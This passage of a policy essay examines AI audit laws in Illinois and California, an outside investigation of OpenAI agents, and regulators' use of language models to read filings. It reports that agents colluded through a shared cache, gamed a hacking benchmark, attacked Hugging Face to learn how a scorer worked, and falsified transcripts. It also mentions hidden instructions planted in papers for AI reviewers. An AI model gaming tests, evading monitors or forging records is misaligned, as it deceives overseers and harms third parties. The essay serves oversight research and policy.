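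A yearly audit also finds breaches late. If they were spread evenly over the year, an auditor who arrived at the end would find them six months after they happened, on average. By then, a company that released models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 would probably have replaced the model involved.

### Who gets the report

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to post an overview of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as in California.

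DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, since the bill exempts unredacted copies that the state holds from public records requests. The attorney general could presumably seek a copy in an investigation, but California's experience with its subpoenas to OpenAI suggests this could be slow. It would be simpler for the auditor to send the full report directly to the state, as auditors in Gujarat's pollution experiment did.

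Failing to commission an audit is a violation, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. If a thorough audit took five specialists a year at $400,000 each, it would cost $2 million, twice the largest fine for a first violation. Even so, few large companies would skip the audit, because anyone could see that the report was missing. The greater risk is that they would commission a cheap one, because the law sets no minimum amount of work.

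The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Audits are partly meant to give regulators such evidence, and the power to redact already limits what the reports reveal. Still, audits could become less effective if this worry leads staff to write less down, because auditors can only check records that exist. A law could reduce that risk by giving companies a fixed time to correct weak controls before the weaknesses are published, while still penalizing false statements.

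### California's voluntary verifiers

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the same day, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, and set up procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for misconduct, poor records or lapses in security. Companies can pay verifiers market rates to assess them, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

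The law gives developers an indirect incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That could help a careful company in court, but also a careless one that found a lenient verifier. Verifiers propose their own tests and methods when they apply, so the agency's criteria will have to prevent them from competing to be the easiest to satisfy.

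AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody can sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors can't do the work if they have a financial or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one of these rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor hoping for a job offer the following month would still have a reason to please the company.

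Illinois will therefore require audits without a state body to supervise the auditors. California will supervise auditors but will not require anyone to hire them, and its registry does not have to open until a year after the Illinois audits begin. A bipartisan federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two approaches. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that large developers hire to audit them.

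### Mandatory standards and evaluators inside companies

In an executive order that autumn, Newsom told state agencies to speed up both laws. Recommendations followed in November, and according to the Governor of California, the advisers on them included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The recommended state standards would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a developer can pass by promising little.

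A bill to carry out those recommendations, AB 1, appeared on December 7. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, is also a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 to place outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies. It would lower the computing threshold tenfold to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses, and add rules on emergency shutdown. It would also cover more companies and extend to model development, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

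An evaluator who works at the developer all year could see a test fail on the day it happens and ask about it before anyone writes a summary. This would help most with models that companies use internally, which governments currently learn about mainly from short summaries. The evaluator would also need the means to search the agents' logs. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, so an evaluator at OpenAI who couldn't search the logs would have known no sooner. Evaluators who work beside the same staff for years may come to share their assumptions, which is an argument for fixed terms.

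### The case against these laws

BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed SB 813. It called a state system of verifiers premature because methods for checking AI are still developing, and it argued that the bill didn't do enough to ensure that the verifiers would be competent and credible.

The first objection has some force, since auditors would often have to judge results that no agreed test can settle. But it applies more to certifying a model as safe than to checking whether a company ran the tests it described, which depends more on access to records than on a mature science of evaluation. The second objection is stronger because SB 813 leaves most of the criteria for the agency to write, and state approval of a weak verifier could be worse than no approval if customers and courts relied on it.

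An earlier draft of SB 813, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, would have created a stronger institution, a state commission on AI standards and safety. It would also have counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The final law defines an audit more narrowly, as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Supervising auditors also costs money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is 8 to 16 times the budget Newsom proposed for the Office of Emergency Services to receive SB 53 filings. Fees on auditors would cover part of the cost, though high fees could discourage small groups of specialists from registering.

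Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, expects critics to say that it favors the leading AI companies by making it harder for others to compete. One reply is that the rules apply only to the most advanced developers, and another is that some of those companies' own employees welcome the bill. But a smaller rival that crossed the lower computing threshold would find it harder to pay for a resident evaluator. A fee proportional to revenue would reduce that problem.

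### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside verification so far has mostly depended on developers' consent. The largest example came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, describe what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

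The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave messages in a shared software cache, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

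They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they didn't simply submit those flags. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had not set up a scorer to read their records, so the calculated flags would have passed.

The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them credits for its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. At the salary assumed earlier, the six days of computing cost as much as employing a specialist for a year. Few auditors could afford that much computing themselves.

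### What the investigators could and couldn't see

OpenAI gave the researchers more access over time. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Each transcript records what an agent did and its reasoning at each step. The researchers' draft reports noted the gaps in this set, and for the third visit OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

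The researchers then tested whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack. An AI office could use the same check on any developer's file if it had a second record that the developer hadn't sorted.

Agents also learned to falsify transcripts, so that a transcript could show one command while the agent ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tricks like this. All those the researchers found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. This problem has no close parallel in company audits, because an auditor of AI agents has to consider whether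 the agents forged the records, as well as whether the client did.

The web version on the site of Redwood Research sets out the limits of the inquiry in detail.

- OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. That excluded earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. These left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the company's own investigation was any good.
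- The researchers couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.
- They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the material, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model.
- OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, beyond the scope and terms of the inquiry. It let them quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100.

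The second limit matters most for regulators. The inquiry examined the agents' conduct closely but not the company's, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which a court or a safety agency would need to know.

The report handled redaction well, though. It opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, but the people vouching for it had seen the removed material. Illinois could require the same statement from its auditors, which would at least tell officials when to ask for the full text.

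METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its own agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts use different definitions, but the discrepancy suggests that outsiders miss a lot when companies choose what to share. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

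### Reviewers who read the fuller version

A less demanding form of verification is to let an outsider read the full version of a risk report and publish an opinion on it. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. In its published review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

When an outside expert reviews a company's full safety report, the public can learn whether someone who has seen the hidden passages still accepts the conclusion. Such a review also takes far less work than an investigation. But the reviewer mostly judges the company's own argument, using evidence the company selected, so the review could expose a weak inference and still miss a failed test that was left out of the report.

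### Two proposals for better audits

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, treat the design of a review as six choices:

1. who conducts it
2. what information the reviewer can use
3. how the reviewer judges compliance
4. what the public learns
5. how the findings affect the company's decisions about its models
6. when the review takes place

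For each choice, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. They accept that reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation, but they think practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

The Illinois law is most detailed on the second and fourth choices. It requires little on the fifth, since a developer doesn't have to fix what the auditor finds or delay a model until it has. Requiring the developer to publish a response to each recommendation would be a modest improvement. The reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe would still judge a company against the framework it wrote, though, which is the law's other weakness.

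*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposes audits with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass the first check and fail the second. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

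METR's six days at OpenAI would probably fall near the bottom of that scale, and AB 1's resident evaluators could get closer to the top with enough access. The levels would be useful even without new audits, because a company could no longer use the same word for a short, narrow review and a year of full access. The level could appear on the first page of an Illinois report.

The difficulty, as BSA points out, is that the standards barely exist yet. But a standard could require the dated thresholds suggested earlier without prescribing tests, and an auditor could check that the company set them before testing and acted on them.

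### How independent the reviewers are

Pollution audits in Gujarat and company audits in the United States suggested five questions about any outside check. Current arrangements for AI do poorly on most of them.

| | Illinois audits from 2028 | California's verifiers | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | OpenAI agreed to the reviewers |
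| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, at market rates | Nobody, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits |
| Who rechecks? | The law names nobody | A state agency can suspend a verifier | Nobody |
| What standard applies? | The law and the developer's own framework | The verifier's methods, under state criteria | Seven agreed questions |
| Who gets the full report? | The developer | The law doesn't say | OpenAI |

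Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Neither rule stops a developer from dropping an auditor that found problems and hiring another the next year, so auditors still have a reason to please their clients.

Working without pay doesn't remove the pressure either. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the influence. But an unpaid reviewer who needs a company's permission to enter is in much the same position as a paid auditor who needs its next contract. A legal right of access would relieve this pressure more than a fee would.

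So few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are hard to apply. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries, as well as California, want mandatory AI audits, so demand for auditors could soon exceed supply. Many of the candidates already test models for the companies they would audit. For example, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. If METR later audited Anthropic under the Illinois law, it would have to check Anthropic's account of how far outside evaluators took part, which would include METR's own work. Illinois allows auditors to contract with safety specialists, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and hire the expertise, but it would draw on the same few people.

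Illinois could remove much of the pressure without spending more. The bill already charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering the law. If there were eight such developers and each audit cost $2 million, each developer could pay $2 million into a state fund. The state could then pay for all eight audits and assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The developers would pay no more than if they had hired the auditors themselves. There are only three or four competent groups, and earlier work for a developer would exclude some of them, so the state might sometimes have only one to choose from, but that auditor would still not depend on the developer for its next job.

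## Software that reads filings, and filers who write for it

Software could do some of the reading that regulators and auditors don't have the staff for. In the earlier worked example, a regulator that could make 20 checks had less than a 1% chance of finding one false claim among 2,000. A program can go through all 2,000 in minutes, but how much that helps depends on what it can do with each claim. Securities regulators have the longest experience with such software because they started with numbers.

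### Tags on financial statements

In 2009 the SEC began requiring listed companies to attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements. About 500 of the largest companies went first, and the smallest joined in 2011. The tags use a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) and come mostly from a standard dictionary. A company with $4.2 billion in revenue tags that number as revenue, in dollars, for a particular year. A program can then pull the same item from thousands of reports without first locating the right table in each one.

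Comparable figures let a regulator spot patterns that no single report would reveal. For example, companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so a result that ends in four-tenths of a cent rounds down. If a company's results almost never end that way, its managers may be raising reported profits slightly so that the figure rounds up. In September 2020 the SEC announced the first settlements from a program that uses data analysis to find this kind of earnings management. Interface, a carpet maker, agreed to pay $5 million, and Fulton Financial, a bank, $1.5 million.

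Investors at first gained less than the SEC had hoped. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around companies' first tagged annual reports. The most likely reason is that only large investors had the software to use the tags, which made others warier of trading with them.

Early tags also contained many mistakes. *Does It Add Up?* (Debreceny et al., 2010) examined the first filings from about 400 companies and found errors in a quarter of them, with a median size of $9.1 million. Many companies had given a number the wrong sign. A program can catch some of these mistakes by adding up the parts and comparing the sum with the total, but it can't tell when a company has put the wrong label on a correct number.

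Companies can also create their own tags when nothing in the dictionary fits, as some with unusual businesses must. But a program can't match a custom tag with anything in another company's report, so a company that uses many of them can disclose everything and still be hard to compare with others. *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2019) found that companies used fewer flattering accounting estimates after tagging began, and that the drop was larger at companies that kept to the standard tags. An AI office that asked for tagged test results would have the same comparison problem if each developer could invent its own label for "evaded the monitor".

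### Elsa at the FDA

Tags help only with facts that someone has labeled in advance. Language models can read ordinary prose, and the FDA has gone further than most regulators in using them. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language-model assistant, for all its staff, from scientific reviewers to investigators. They use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code.

That same month, FDA officials told a conference that Elsa couldn't invent facts if staff used it on a library of documents, according to RAPS. In July, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one of them said. The two accounts may describe different uses, since a model that answers from a fixed set of documents usually invents less than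 one that answers from memory. But reviewers who are short of time are the most likely to skip checking its output.

In May 2026 the FDA released the fourth version of its AI tool, Elsa, along with a platform that joins more than 40 sources of applications and other submissions. Staff previously had to gather material and give it to Elsa, which can now draw on the agency's data directly. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* lists custom agents and quantitative analysis among the new features. This direct access should reduce invented citations, and it could let a reviewer compare an application with what the same company told the agency years ago.

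The FDA says tasks that took reviewers two to three days now take six minutes with its AI tool, Elsa, according to Fox Rothschild's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*. That would make them 160 to 240 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. If a reviewer then spent half a day verifying the output, the work would be only four to six times faster, which is still a large gain. The FDA's figure doesn't show how often Elsa was wrong or how long staff took to check its output.

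The tool has not made up for missing staff either. In November 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency was still recovering from the previous year's departures. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) had described uncertainty about the AI program itself after turnover among the agency's leaders.

The SEC set up its own AI task force in August 2025 but appears to have published much less than the FDA about how its staff use language models on filings. Neither agency seems to have published an error rate.

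### What false alarms cost

The software's error rate matters because people have to check whatever it flags. Suppose a program reads all 2,000 claims in the buried filing. It has an 80% chance of flagging the one false claim, and it wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, or about 100 claims. A regulator with 20 checks can follow up about a fifth of the flags, so the probability of detecting the false claim rises sixteenfold, from 0.0095 to about 0.15. That is still well below the 0.38 the regulator achieved with a key-claim index and no software.

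Reducing the program's false alarms would improve detection more than reducing the number of false claims it misses. If the program never missed the false claim but still raised 100 false alarms, detection would reach only 0.19. If it still missed one false claim in five but wrongly flagged only 1% of the true ones, detection would be about 0.72.

Software also works well with the index. With 50 claims and the original error rates, the program would raise two or three false alarms, so the regulator could check every flag, and detection would be at least 0.76. Detection for the vague filing would stay at 0.05, because that filing contains no claims that software can test.

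### Summaries of bloated reports

A regulator might prefer a shorter version of the filing to a list of flags. In *Bloated Disclosures: Can ChatGPT Help Investors Process Information?*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev tested how much a language model could shorten company documents without losing what investors cared about. They had it summarize transcripts of calls with investors and the section of the annual report where managers explain the year's results. They set no target length, and the summaries were often more than 70% shorter than the originals.

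The summaries strengthened the tone of the original documents, whether positive or negative. They also explained the stock market's reaction to the documents better than the full texts did, which suggests that much of the removed text was padding.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev then used the percentage of text the model removed as a measure of "bloat". A 20,000-word document with a 5,000-word summary would score 75%. Companies with more bloated documents had share prices that reflected information less efficiently, and bigger gaps between what well-informed traders and others knew. The measure improves on accounting researchers' earlier readability scores because it counts repetition as well as long words. But like those scores, it can't show whether a company padded its report on purpose.

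The result is good news for an investor who wants the gist, but less useful to a regulator looking for one false claim. A summary keeps what seems important, and the filer has made the damaging item look unimportant. If the summary omits that item, the regulator is worse off than with the full text, because it may believe that someone has read the whole filing. Asking a targeted question, such as "list every test that the developer stopped early", is safer than asking for a summary.

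### Writing for the machine

Programs downloaded companies' annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies expecting more machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process. The study measured expected machine readership by automated downloads and by the share of a company's stock owned by investors who use AI.

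Companies also changed their wording. Until 2011, programs that scored the tone of financial documents often used a general-purpose psychology dictionary, which counts neutral accounting terms such as "liability" as negative. That year Loughran and McDonald published a word list made for finance, and investors began using it in their software. Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers then cut their use of the list's negative words, compared with companies that had few. A similar change followed the release of the language model BERT in 2018. Better business is an unlikely explanation for the timing, since publishing a word list does not improve a company's prospects.

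Software that scores voices also rated managers at these companies as more positive and excited on calls with investors. The filings may have been as accurate as before, but the software's reading of them became less informative because companies were writing to improve their scores.

Companies can also disclose more when software reads their filings. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in the notes to their accounts once they had to tag those numbers in detail for software to read. Software probably improves disclosure when it extracts specific facts and weakens it when it scores general impressions such as tone, because a company can change its tone more easily than the amount it owes.

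Filers can also write instructions to the software. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, with instructions in white or tiny text telling AI reviewers to give a favorable assessment. A regulator can strip out hidden text before its software reads a filing, but it can do much less about a developer that runs its draft through a model like the regulator's and rewrites each passage until the model stops flagging it.

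### Finding, comparing and judging

Suppose a developer files a report saying that its model evaded its monitor in 3 of 400 attempts and that the risk is therefore low. A reviewer might want software to do any of three jobs.

1. **Find the evidence.** The program locates the test results behind the claim. Language models do this well, and a person can confirm the answer by opening the page.
2. **Check consistency.** The program compares the 3 with the number in the raw logs, the public system card and last quarter's filing. Models are good at this too, provided that both statements are in the files and use the same definitions. Nothing in the files will contradict a test that the developer left out.
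3. **Judge the argument.** The program decides whether 3 evasions in 400 attempts justify calling the risk low. That depends on whether the attempts resembled real use, whether the model knew it was being tested, and how much damage one evasion could do.

AI systems are already better than experts at some research that can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on designing experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In both cases the agents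 could try something, see the score and try again, which they cannot do with a safety argument about a future catastrophe because it has no score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge work that has no objective score. A model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was better by at least two points. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

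Baig and colleagues found that the models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question shown with them, even though the instructions warned against this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. A model with this bias might approve a filing with weak answers because it addressed every item on the regulator's list.

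Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both came out after Fable 5 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank models with similar scores.

People compare less well with the models than the headline figures suggest. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other was 53%, close to chance. When a reader raised this in the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Choosing between research proposals also differs from finding a hole in a safety case, so the results are only a rough guide to how a model would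 do on a filing. They still suggest that an office should have two officials discuss each important argument, because one official working alone might not be much more reliable than the software.

A regulator could test its own software more directly on old filings whose flaws it already knows. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to a conference, with reviewers' soundness scores as the correct answers. The regulator could also plant false claims in copies of other filings, then count how many the software catches and how many true claims it flags.

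### Reading a developer's filing with its own model

The companies that make the best software for reading filings are mostly the ones whose filings an AI office has to check. At OpenAI, for example, METR's investigators relied on one of the company's own models to sort the agents' records.

Using the developer's own model to read its filing can cause problems even if the developer rigs nothing. The developer knows the model better than the regulator does and can test drafts of the filing on it as often as it likes. If the developer also used the model to draft the filing, the model may rate it too favorably. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tend to rate their own writing above other people's, and that this preference was stronger in models better at recognizing their own writing. If the office uses the model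 over the internet, the developer might also see which passages officials are asking about. And when the filing is about whether the model deceives people, using the model to check the filing partly assumes that the model is honest.

Using a rival's model avoids some of these problems, but rivals have their own reasons to be harsh or lenient, and models trained on similar data may miss the same things. An office could run two companies' models on the same filing and have staff look first at where the results differ. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers, which would keep its questions private, but such models are usually less capable.

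Changing models also has drawbacks. The FDA moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini in March 2026, and Fox Rothschild notes that this raised compliance questions for drug companies. A new model may flag passages that the old one accepted, so two companies with similar filings could get different treatment. An office could keep a fixed set of test filings with known errors and run each new model on it before relying on that model, to check whether it misses errors that the old one caught.
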